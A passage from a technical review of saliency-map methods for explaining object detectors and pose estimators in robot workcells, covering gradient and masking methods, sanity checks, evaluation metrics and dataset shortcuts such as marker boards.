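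The toolkit offers two basic methods. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives a cleaner map. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

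For the mug whose handle or rim is enough by itself, the plain gradient was zero everywhere. Along the path from black to the full image, however, the score rises until both parts reach half brightness and then stays at 1, so Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each part. Either method can be combined with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. According to a warning in the toolkit's interface, the SmoothGrad versions can take up to ten minutes.

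Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the four variants to three detectors trained on COCO, the single-stage SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN. With EfficientDet, the map for an edge sometimes lay near that edge. With Faster R-CNN, the maps showed a sharp checkerboard pattern. The researchers also trained SSD to find underwater debris with six backbones, the networks that extract a detector's features. With VGG16, the map for the top edge of a chain covered the chain's upper half, and the map for the bottom edge covered its lower half. The other backbones did not show this correspondence, and the difference held over ten randomly chosen images. Someone who has learned to read edge maps from one detector may therefore be unable to read those from another.

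### Tracing errors and showing many objects

The separate maps are most useful when a detection is partly right. In one image, EfficientDet found a cat but drew a box (IoU 0.69) that cut off part of its tail. The map for the bottom edge highlighted the end of the tail, so that part of the tail influenced the detector. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the error to nearby features of a computer monitor. In another image, the detector drew one box around several chairs, and the edge maps spread over all of them.

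For a missed object, the toolkit explains the candidate box closest to where the detection should have been. When EfficientDet missed a motorcycle, the map highlighted the tank and throttle, but the candidate's confidence was 0.13, well below the threshold of 0.5. EfficientDet also missed a couch, at a confidence of 0.31, probably because a cat lying on it hid part of it. A robot's operator could clear the view of the couch but would gain little from doing so for the motorcycle.

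The explanations remain guesses until someone tests them by changing the image. When EfficientDet labelled a dog as a cat, the maps highlighted background stripes along the dog's body, and Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the detector had mistaken the stripes for a long tail. They could have tested this directly by painting over the stripes and running the detector again.

With five maps per detection, a tray of ten parts produces 50 maps. To show all the objects in one picture, the toolkit takes one kind of map, such as the label maps, and reduces each object's map to a simple shape in the same colour as its box. The shape can be an ellipse, a set of contour lines, a cluster of dots or a convex polygon drawn around the hot pixels.

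### Which method scored best

Padmanabhan and colleagues used deletion and insertion tests to compare the methods. They tracked seven quantities, including the class probability, the IoU with the original box and the distance the box moved. They also did this in two ways, either following the original candidate box however weak it became, or looking only at the detections that survived filtering. With two tests, seven quantities and two settings, this makes 28 measures. Their summary ranks the methods from 1 to 4 on eight of these, covering class probability and IoU. Adding up the eight ranks gives the following totals, where the best possible is 8 and the worst is 32:

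| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29 | 32 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 14 | 17 | 21 |

Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad has the best total over the three detectors, which is also the paper's conclusion. The published ranking puts plain Guided Backpropagation first for Faster R-CNN, which contradicts the paper's rule that the lowest sum ranks first. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and the methods performed similarly when Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the scores across all detectors together.

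For a gripper, the edge results matter more than which method did best overall. No method explained both the label and the edges well on every detector. On Faster R-CNN, deleting the pixels that the edge maps ranked highest disturbed the box so little that the researchers called these maps unfaithful. With Guided Backpropagation on EfficientDet, a map that merged the label map with the four edge maps was more faithful to the label than the label map alone, which suggests that some pixels important for the edges also affected the label.

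### Robot A and Robot B

In the toolkit's user study, 52 people, including researchers, students, engineers and office secretaries, answered ten questions each. Seven questions each showed a detection with maps from two methods, called "Robot A" and "Robot B". Participants rated Robot A's explanation against Robot B's on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. Padmanabhan and colleagues treated each answer as a game between the two methods and computed Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, starting every method at 1,000 points.

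People preferred Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad for SSD and EfficientDet, and Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad for Faster R-CNN. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe this as consistent with the deletion and insertion results. People and the tests agree on the best method overall, but for individual detectors they agree only on SSD. The 364 comparisons cover three detectors and six pairs of methods, or only about 20 comparisons for each combination, so the margin of error on any one pairing is about 22 percentage points either way.

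The instructions may also have influenced the ratings. Before starting, participants saw sample maps with comments, which were favourable when the important pixels lay on the object and described maps with heat elsewhere as "highly noisy". People who had just read these comments would probably favour smooth maps concentrated on the object, regardless of which pixels the detector had used. As in the D-RISE study, the ratings measure plausibility.

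The other three questions asked which of the four shapes best summarised all the detections in an image. Participants chose the convex polygon in 89 of 156 answers (57%). In 18 answers they rejected all four, mostly for images with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones. A bin full of parts would often exceed both limits.

### Does the heat lie near the right edge?

*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) also makes five gradient maps per detection, for Faster R-CNN and the single-stage detector RetinaNet. It averages the maps over 20 noisy copies of the image. Because noise can shift the boxes, it matches detections between copies only if their IoU is at least 0.7.

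They then tested whether each edge's map highlighted the corresponding side of the object. They divided the object's true outline into thirds and measured, for example, how much of the left edge's hot area fell in the left third, with the middle third as a comparison. They report substantial overlap with the expected sides and attribute some low values to maps that highlighted features unrelated to the object's class. Their sample contained only detections with confidence above 0.9, so the test gives little evidence about the doubtful detections that an operator most needs to check.

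The test also assumes that a detector uses the left side of an object to place the left edge. This is reasonable for a box lying open on a table. But if a cloth hides the left side, the detector may estimate the edge from the rest of the object, and a faithful map would then fail the test.

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Guoyang Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FullGrad-CAM++. This method keeps the gradient at each grid position instead of averaging it as Grad-CAM does, so the map can single out one detection. A user experiment covered in a later section used FullGrad-CAM++.

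Liu and colleagues then trained the combination itself, adjusting it to make the resulting maps as similar as possible to maps of human attention, which raises plausibility by design. This reduced faithfulness for image classifiers but improved both plausibility and faithfulness for object detectors, possibly because the detector maps had been poor to begin with. In the same study, human attention maps generally scored higher on faithfulness than the gradient-based maps for detectors, even though a record of where people look contains no information about the detector. The detectors may have relied on the same regions as people, but the result also shows that a map can do well on such tests without being computed from the model.

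### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

The random-weights test checks whether a map depends on what the model has learned. It replaces the trained weights with random numbers, which destroys the model's ability to recognise anything, and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, the original map could not have shown what the model had learned to look for.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods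 still showed a clear outline of the object when the network could no longer recognize anything.

Randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of the values in the Integrated Gradients map almost at once, which changed the areas marked as positive and negative evidence. But the sizes of the values still traced the bird in the example image. A heatmap that shows only these sizes would therefore look much the same for a trained and an untrained network.

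The image itself contributes a lot to these maps, even when the network's weights are random. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the image shows through even when the gradient is random. The structure of a convolutional network has a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with a single 3 by 3 filter followed by a ReLU. In a uniform region, every position has the same pattern of active and inactive units, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The map therefore outlines objects without any training, much like an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model. Since people expect a heatmap to follow an object's outline, they can easily mistake the outline for evidence that the model recognised the object.

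In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on images with randomly assigned labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

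### The test on object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to the detectors and methods in their toolkit. For the random-weights test, they examined maps for the label and for the box edges on 15 COCO images. They used SSIM (structural similarity), a standard index that is 1 for identical images, to measure how similar the label maps remained. They also judged the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map from the random network looked like the output of an edge detector, whether its texture had changed and whether it contained artefacts. Each criterion added or subtracted a point, and any combination of detector and method that met at least one criterion got an extra point, so the maximum was 7.

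| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The scores vary more between detectors than between methods. The paper concludes that the detector matters more, but a simpler explanation accounts for part of this. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet has none, so the two methods are the same on that detector. The plain gradient had already passed the random-weights test on classifiers, so the high score does not show that EfficientDet makes Guided Backpropagation trustworthy. On Faster R-CNN, the checkerboard pattern persisted with random weights and kept the SSIM high.

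The paper is inconsistent about which maps passed. According to its results section, all the methods pass because every map changed to some extent. According to its conclusion, SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights and only EfficientDet passes both tests. The experiments can't support the claim that only EfficientDet passes both, because the researchers ran the scrambled-label test only on a version of SSD trained on the underwater debris. All four methods passed that test, although for some objects only the texture and intensity of the map changed. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore suggest running the checks separately for each class of object. For a robot, that would mean checking the maps for the particular parts it handles.

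This is hard to reconcile with the toolkit's own results. Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad did best on deletion and insertion and pleased the participants most, yet it scored only 1 out of 7 on the random-weights test with Faster R-CNN. Either the method explains the trained detector well despite failing that test, or one of the tests is misleading. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* also uses weight randomization to check its joint-evidence method on DETR, and gives an example.

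### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the same conflict on classifiers. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the random-weights test but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred each map's hottest regions in the image and measured the drop in the model's score. They attribute the conflict to two properties of the random-weights test.

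One is that it rewards noise. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero on average and only $C_2$ remains in the numerator. With variances of 0.05 and the usual constant of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.009. A "method" that ignores the model and draws fresh noise each time would thus get a nearly perfect result. The gradient of a deep network resembles noise, which helps explain why it passes so easily.

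A faithful map can also keep some of its structure when the top layers are randomized, contrary to the test's assumption, because the lower layers still work. If they don't respond to a plain tabletop, no layer above them can, so the tabletop should have low saliency whatever the weights higher up. Similarly, regions that strongly activate the lower layers tend to dominate the output even when the weights above are random. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single neuron. If one group of inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained strongly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed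 similar too.

The choice of task can also determine the test's result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the original failures may be artefacts of the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues used. If each image contains one object on an empty background, a trained and an untrained network may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight. Images of a single part on a bare table have the same problem. A tray with several different parts would make a better test image.

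Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their first version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes from the bottom layers up. This mostly worsened the scores of the gradient-based methods, which had benefited from their noise. The largest gap between methods fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

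Their other version does away with the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much the map's entropy $\xi$, a measure of how disordered its values are, rises relative to the original:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map from the trained network and $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random one. This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the original result. A control that assigned heat at random should come last, but in some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below it. No method did best on every model and dataset.

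The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat when they randomized the network, so all the methods passed in the weakest sense. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check of this kind. That seems right, because a map that stays the same after complete randomization cannot help anyone debug a detector, and a robot's developer can run the check in an afternoon. Passing shows only that the weights affect the map, not that the hot regions caused the detection.

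### A limit on what some maps can show

Even with better tests, some questions could not be answered from a saliency map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values in its map add up to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline. It is linear if the map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

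The problem already appears with a single patch of the image. Let $x$ be its brightness, with 0 for the black baseline and 1 for the current image, and take two detectors:

- Detector A's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1.
- Detector B's score rises from 0 to 0.75 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls to 0.5 at $x = 1$.

Integrated Gradients gives the patch a value of 0.5 in both cases, because that is the total change from the baseline. But if a shadow dims the patch by 10%, A's score drops to 0.45 while B's rises to 0.60. Since the two maps are identical, any rule an operator uses to predict the direction from the map alone will give the same answer for both detectors and be wrong about one of them.

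Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to models with many features and to practical tasks, including finding spurious features. For example, a detector may have learned to associate a sticker with a part. In their image experiments, too, the methods often performed close to random guessing.

The theorem shows only that such methods can fail on some networks. If a detector's score changes almost linearly between the baseline and the image, the map does predict the effect of a small change, but you can't tell from the map whether the score changes this way. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and D-RISE. In the example, the gradient is 0.5 for detector A and −1 for B, so it correctly predicts the effect of slight dimming. But it wrongly suggests that blacking out the patch would raise B's score, which would actually fall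 to 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a more elaborate attribution method. An engineer can test whether a shadow moves the right edge of a box by darkening that part of the image by different amounts and recording $x_{\max}$ each time. Testing 20 brightness levels on 50 images takes 1,000 detector runs, a fifth of what D-RISE typically needs for one image. The result is in pixels, so the engineer can compare it directly with the gripper's clearance, but it applies only to the shadows and parts in those images.

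## Two robot workcells: a shared workspace and a battery assembly table

Most of the results so far come from everyday photographs, but Andres and colleagues tested saliency maps on YOLOv8 detectors in two robot workcells. In one, a person and a robot arm share a workspace, and the detector has to find the person and the arm's gripper. The dataset for this workcell has 96 images from three camera positions, with at most one person and one gripper in each. They used 72 images for training and 6 for validation, and computed saliency maps for the other 18.

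In the other workcell, a camera points straight down at a table where an arm assembles battery kits. The dataset has only 7 images, and its classes are single batteries, battery holders, two components labelled "bms_a" and "bms_b", and "unknown object". Because there were so few images, the researchers computed saliency maps for all of them, including any used to train the detector. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 69 single batteries, or about ten identical parts per image.

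### Hiding one battery when nine others remain

The ordinary deletion test can fail when an image contains identical parts. For a detector, the test removes pixels from most to least salient and tracks the highest confidence among all detections of the target's class. Suppose an image shows two batteries, each covering 5% of it, and the detector reports each with a confidence of 0.9 while it is visible. A perfect map for the left battery ranks that battery's pixels first. After they are removed, the detector still reports the right battery at 0.9, so the confidence curve stays flat. If the right battery's pixels rank last, the area under the curve is about 0.9, which is close to the worst possible score.

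D-Deletion, which Andres and colleagues introduced, counts a detection only if it also overlaps the target's box. At step $k$ it records

$$\max_j \; O_j^k \cdot [C_j^k = C_t] \cdot [\mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j^k) > \gamma]$$

where $O$ is the confidence, $C$ the class label, $L$ the box and $\gamma$ a threshold. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ordinary test leaves out the last bracket. In the example, the recorded value now drops to 0 once 5% of the pixels are gone, so the area is at most 0.045.

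The same D-RISE maps for the real single batteries scored 0.621 on the ordinary test and 0.031 on D-Deletion. The choice of test also changes which method ranks first. Averaged over the five classes on the battery table, LIME ranks first on the ordinary test (0.200, against 0.245 for D-RISE and 0.286 for RISE), while D-RISE ranks first on D-Deletion (0.034, against 0.084 for LIME and 0.147 for RISE).

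### LIME, RISE and D-RISE compared

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into segments of similar pixels, hides random sets of them and fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \pi(z_i) \Bigl( f(z_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_k \beta_k z_{ik} \Bigr)^2$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is 1 if segment $k$ is visible in version $i$ of the image, and $\pi$ gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the heat of segment $k$. Andres and colleagues used 100 segments and 1,000 versions per image. They used 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid for RISE and D-RISE. Each grid cell was visible a quarter of the time.

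| Object | Method | Deletion | D-Deletion | Hottest point in box | Heat inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | LIME | 0.076 | 0.063 | 100% | 35.0% |
| Person | RISE | 0.183 | 0.124 | 75% | 19.1% |
| Person | D-RISE | 0.126 | 0.082 | 87.5% | 20.4% |
| Gripper | LIME | 0.469 | 0.032 | 100% | 2.2% |
| Gripper | RISE | 0.264 | 0.006 | 100% | 1.1% |
| Gripper | D-RISE | 0.278 | 0.006 | 100% | 1.1% |
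| Single battery | LIME | 0.755 | 0.281 | 32% | 2.5% |
| Single battery | RISE | 0.766 | 0.436 | 1% | 1.3% |
| Single battery | D-RISE | 0.621 | 0.031 | 100% | 2.1% |

The pointing-game comparison for single batteries, with scores of 0.32, 0.01 and 1.00, is partly unfair to LIME and RISE. Both make one map for the whole class, and a map with one hottest point can normally hit only one of the ten batteries in an image. RISE could therefore have scored at most about 7 out of 69, or 10%. For battery holders, of which there seem to have been three per image, RISE scored 33%, the most a class map could get. LIME can exceed this limit, probably because all the pixels in a segment share one value, so its hottest segment may cover several batteries.

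The limit doesn't fully explain the results, though, because RISE hit only 1 battery in 69. The cause is probably the same as for the mug with two sufficient parts. With ten batteries on the table, the class score stays high as long as a mask leaves any one of them visible. If each battery filled one grid cell, a mask would hide all ten only about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$). Hiding a particular battery therefore barely changes the score, and the location of the hottest point depends on noise. D-RISE avoids this because its score requires overlap with the target box. D-Deletion also measures this, which gives D-RISE an advantage on the new test, but that advantage is appropriate for a robot that has to pick up one particular battery.

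In the shared workspace, where no class appears twice, the methods' results are much closer. LIME did best on people and worst on grippers, which Andres and colleagues attribute to object size. With 100 segments, an average segment covers 1% of the image, whereas removing the top 0.6% of pixels in D-RISE's ranking was enough to make the gripper detection disappear. LIME also places a larger share of its heat inside the person's box, probably in part because its linear fit gives irrelevant segments a coefficient near zero, while RISE and D-RISE add a positive offset to the whole background.

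The RISE and D-RISE maps for one person both highlighted the head, but the faces in this dataset are blurred to protect people's privacy. If the researchers also trained the detector on blurred images, it may have learned to use the blur as a cue for "person", like the coloured dots that Petsiuk and colleagues placed beside fire hydrants. Images from a camera in a working cell would not have this blur. Running the detector on the original images would show whether it relies on the blur, and this would be worth doing because the detector is meant to keep people safe.

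D-RISE's gripper scores differ widely between the two deletion tests, at 0.278 on one and 0.006 on the other, although there was no second gripper to explain the difference. Andres and colleagues describe the gap between the tests as minor when each class appears only once, which is true for people but not for grippers. The prediction changed after the same share of pixels was removed, with or without the overlap requirement, so there was apparently no other "gripper" box at that point. My best guess is that false "gripper" detections appeared later, as the test erased more of the image.

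With a coarser 4 by 4 grid of masks, the ordinary score averaged over both classes fell from 0.202 to 0.054, while D-Deletion changed little, from 0.044 to 0.050. The false boxes therefore seem to depend on the pattern in which the test erases the image.

### Masks that follow the image's segments

A square grid pays no attention to what is in the picture, so one cell may cover half a battery and a piece of table. D-MFPP, the method that Andres and colleagues propose, divides the image into segments of similar pixels at several scales and hides random sets of these instead. It weights the masks with the same similarity score as D-RISE. Because the segments depend on the picture, every image needs new masks. The D-Deletion scores, where lower is better, were:

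| Masks | D-RISE, shared workspace | D-MFPP, shared workspace | D-RISE, battery table | D-MFPP, battery table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.041 |

D-MFPP did better than D-RISE with 500 masks but worse with 10,000. Its maps also look cleaner and have more of their saliency inside the box, about 16% compared with 11% for D-RISE in the shared workspace. D-MFPP's drawback is that a segment may combine an important feature with an unimportant one, and using more masks cannot separate them.

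D-MFPP's score in the shared workspace got worse between 500 and 1,000 masks. More masks should not worsen the score on average, so some of these differences are probably noise. One simple way to check is to draw two independent sets of masks and correlate the resulting maps. *GeoXplain* (2026) did this for RISE on weather models and found that the average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. Both figures fit the formula $N/(N+480)$, as expected if the noise variance falls in proportion to the number of masks $N$. The formula would give a correlation of 0.51 for 500 masks and 0.91 for 5,000. The constant would be different for a battery detector, but two sets of masks are enough to estimate it.

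Andres and colleagues also tried a sliding window with D-RISE's similarity score. This method produced no usable maps for people at any window size, because a window of 32 or 64 pixels hides too little of a person to disturb the detection. Its high scores, with up to 98% of the heat inside the box, exclude the cases in which it failed.

### What the map can show without class probabilities

For the question of whether a robot has identified an object correctly, the most important detail in the study is a change to the similarity score. The original D-RISE score multiplies the overlap of the boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and the confidence. The standard YOLOv8 interface returned only the top class and its confidence for each box, so Andres and colleagues dropped the class factor:

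$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot O_j$$

This formula does not include the class label. Suppose the target is a battery, with class scores of 0.90 for "battery" and 0.05 for "battery holder". When a mask hides one end of it, the detector reports a holder in nearly the same place, with an IoU of 0.9 and class scores of 0.10 and 0.85. The full D-RISE score would be 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.85 = 0.13, so the mask would count as harmful to the detection. The shortened score is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77, as if the mask had barely affected the detection.

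The map still reflects some class evidence, however. Ultralytics' *Detection Head*, a glossary page from the company that develops YOLOv8, lists a separate objectness score only for YOLO versions 1 to 5. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained*, YOLOv8 has one branch for boxes and another for class scores. The value that Andres and colleagues call objectness must therefore be the highest class score. If hiding a feature lowers that score, the map will show the feature as important unless another class takes over, in which case the map may not show it.

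These maps can thus show what the detector needs to draw a box in this place and give it some label with confidence. They can't reliably show why the label is "bms_a" and not "bms_b", which an operator would want to know if the two components look alike. It wouldn't help to compute a map for each label and compare them, as Petsiuk and colleagues did for the television labelled as a microwave, because the shortened formula gives the same map for both labels when the box is the same.

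The omission is easy to repair. NVIDIA's documentation for its robotics software describes YOLOv8's raw output as 8,400 candidates with 84 numbers each, four for the box and 80 for the class probabilities. A developer who reads these numbers before the software filters out duplicates can restore the full score without changing the network. Setting the score to zero whenever the label differs from the target's is even simpler and requires only the standard output.

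### How far the results carry

Andres and colleagues defend their small datasets by noting that the scenes hardly vary. That is reasonable for a camera fixed above one table, but it doesn't make the scores precise. The paper gives two sets of results for D-RISE with 5,000 masks on the battery images. The D-Deletion scores are 0.034 and 0.043, a larger gap than any between D-RISE and D-MFPP on those images. The ordinary deletion scores differ even more, at 0.245 and 0.365.

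The detector's size had a larger effect than the choice of method, but the scores didn't rise or fall steadily with size. In the shared workspace, D-RISE's D-Deletion score was 0.093 for the nano version of YOLOv8, 0.229 for small, 0.044 for medium and 0.157 for large. Without several training runs for each size, the effect of size can't be separated from chance. The results for image size have a similar problem, because each image size had its own newly trained detector. Halving the width and height worsened the score from 0.044 to 0.170, but halving them again improved it to 0.076.

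Schneidereit, Gohrenz and Breuß (2025), in *Object detection characteristics in a learning factory environment using YOLOv8*, controlled the images much more tightly. They photographed 15 cylindrical workpieces of different colours and materials in a model factory, placing each one in the same positions under the same light and camera angles so that only the workpiece's appearance changed. They trained 92 YOLOv8 models, nearly all to find a single kind of workpiece. Yellow pieces, which stood out from the factory, were among the easiest to locate, and the black piece was the hardest, probably because many factory parts are black. Factors other than colour also mattered, since the grey piece was easier to locate than the black and red ones despite the factory's grey base plate.

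Their heatmaps suggest the same problem with background colours. For a piece of red acrylic glass, which the detector found with about 96% confidence, the map also highlighted a red connector and parts of a red wall. But it did not highlight a similar connector on the other side, and it marked a corner of the image for no apparent reason. A detector that detects only one class has to separate red workpieces from everything else in the factory, so some response to other red parts is plausible. The maps are for only one image, and the researchers did not cover the connector to see whether the detection changed, so the matched photographs are stronger evidence about colour than the heatmaps.

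### Thousands of detector runs per map

Computing time limits where a robot could use such maps. In tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, D-RISE with 5,000 masks took 170 seconds per image for Faster R-CNN, more than twice as long as for YOLOv3. Newer detectors are faster. Ultralytics reports 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image for the five sizes of YOLO26 on a data-centre GPU, so 5,000 runs would take between 8.5 and 59 seconds, excluding the time to make and apply the masks. Using 500 masks would cut this to between 0.9 and 6 seconds, but the maps would be noisier.

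On the battery table, a delay of several seconds may be acceptable because the parts lie still between picks. In the shared workspace, that delay is far too long for live supervision, since a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 12 metres in 8.5 seconds. The maps are useful there mainly for checking the detector before installation and investigating errors afterwards.

*Removing Infrastructure Barriers in Human-Robot Collaboration Through Wireless Reconfigurable Cells* (2026) describes a workcell whose designers chose a YOLO detector because they needed very low latency. The system ignores all object boxes while a hand is in view. This rule guards against one known cause of error, a hand covering a part, but does not explain any detection.

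Faster methods exist, but each has a drawback. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024) computes a full saliency map for the first frame of a video, then moves and rescales it as a tracker follows the object. The map keeps its original pattern, so it would not show that the detector had started relying on a glove that had just appeared beside the part.

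The system in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) instead recomputes the map about four times a second. It uses LayerCAM, a gradient-based method related to Grad-CAM, to explain YOLOv8 and YOLOv12, and an augmented-reality headset overlays the map on the real objects. A user can walk around a part or cover it with a hand and watch the map change. The map explains a class rather than a single detection. In one example, the map for a can of beans also highlighted a similar-looking can of pet food. This would make it hard to explain the detection of one battery among ten, but it helps users find objects that the detector might confuse.

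*PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds the explanation into the detector. It trains a one-stage detector to compare the features at each position with a learned prototype for every class. The similarity scores determine the label and also serve as the heatmap, so the map needs no extra runs or gradients. The map supplies the class evidence missing from the shortened D-RISE score, but it again combines all objects of a class. A workcell would also have to replace its detector to use this method.

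## Markers in the background of a pose estimator for grasping

Grasping a part requires its distance and orientation, which a bounding box in the image does not give. Robots often store suitable grasps relative to the object, such as fingers closing across a handle, and use the object's estimated pose to convert them into arm coordinates, as Thalhammer, Leitner and colleagues (2020) did with a mobile robot in *PyraPose*. Any error in the pose carries over to the grasp. If the estimated rotation is off by 10° and the handle is 100 mm from the object's origin, the fingers can close about 17 mm from the handle. Assembly tolerates even less error, and *DOPER* (Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay, 2026) gives the example of grasping a small cable connector and inserting it into a tight receptacle.

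### True poses from printed markers

People can draw boxes on photographs by hand, but they can't easily read an exact rotation off a picture. Dataset makers therefore often use printed markers, black-and-white squares whose corners software can locate precisely. Linemod, one of the most common benchmarks for pose estimation, got its true poses this way. As Hinterstoisser, Lepetit and colleagues describe in *Model Based Training, Detection and Pose Estimation of Texture-Less 3D Objects*, they stuck each of 15 objects to the centre of a flat board with markers on it, added clutter, and took more than 1,100 images per object from all sides. The object never moved on its board, so its pose relative to the camera is

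$$T_{\text{camera} \leftarrow \text{object}} = T_{\text{camera} \leftarrow \text{board}} \; T_{\text{board} \leftarrow \text{object}}$$

The markers give the first factor, and the second is the same in every image of a given object. According to TU Graz's dataset page *Object Detection and 3D Pose Estimation*, each object's origin was the centre of the marker board.

The markers stayed visible in the images, so a network could get a perfect score by locating them and ignoring the object. It would then fail on a worktable without markers.

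The usual way of splitting the images makes this shortcut easy to miss. In *EfficientPose*, Bukschat and Vetter (2020) trained their network on about 15% of the images and reached 97.35% accuracy on others from the same recordings, with the same board and clutter. Kaskman, Zakharov and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *HomebrewedDB* that training on real Linemod images so similar to the test images inevitably leads to overfitting. Their own dataset also has a visible marker board, but they encourage training on computer renderings rather than real images.

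Govi and colleagues chose EfficientPose partly because it works on the whole image, including the markers. It also has separate subnetworks for the label, box, rotation and translation, so one can compute a saliency map for each.

### From a class score to a rotation

Grad-CAM discards negative values because they count as evidence against a class. For a rotation this makes no sense, since a patch that lowers an angle by 0.2 radians matters as much as one that raises it by 0.2. Govi and colleagues therefore kept the negative gradients. In the plain gradient map this changes little, because the standard version already takes absolute values. In Grad-CAM they changed two steps. They pooled the gradients of each feature map $F_t$ by magnitude instead of averaging them, and they replaced the ReLU with absolute values:

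$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{\partial r}{\partial F_t^{ij}} \right)^2}, \qquad L = \sum_t \left| \alpha_t F_t \right|$$

Here $r$ is the predicted rotation. If a feature has a gradient of 2 at one position and −2 at another, the average is 0, so ordinary Grad-CAM gives the feature no weight, while the new weight is about 2.8. Govi and colleagues chose to use three consecutive layers of the rotation subnetwork, stacked together.

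The adapted Grad-CAM still gives each feature map a single weight, so it keeps the weakness that made the original highlight every cup in the picture. For example, the rotation estimate could depend on a feature that responds to the sharp corners of the ape's ears, and the map would then highlight the corners of the markers too. The plain gradient avoids this problem because it gives each pixel its own derivative.

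### One map on the ape, the other on the markers

On two images of a toy ape, Govi and colleagues used the same network to compute one plain gradient map for the label and one for the rotation. The label's map was concentrated on the ape, while the rotation's map was more scattered and spread to the marker board. An operator who saw only the label's map would have missed this spread, even though the gripper depends on the rotation.

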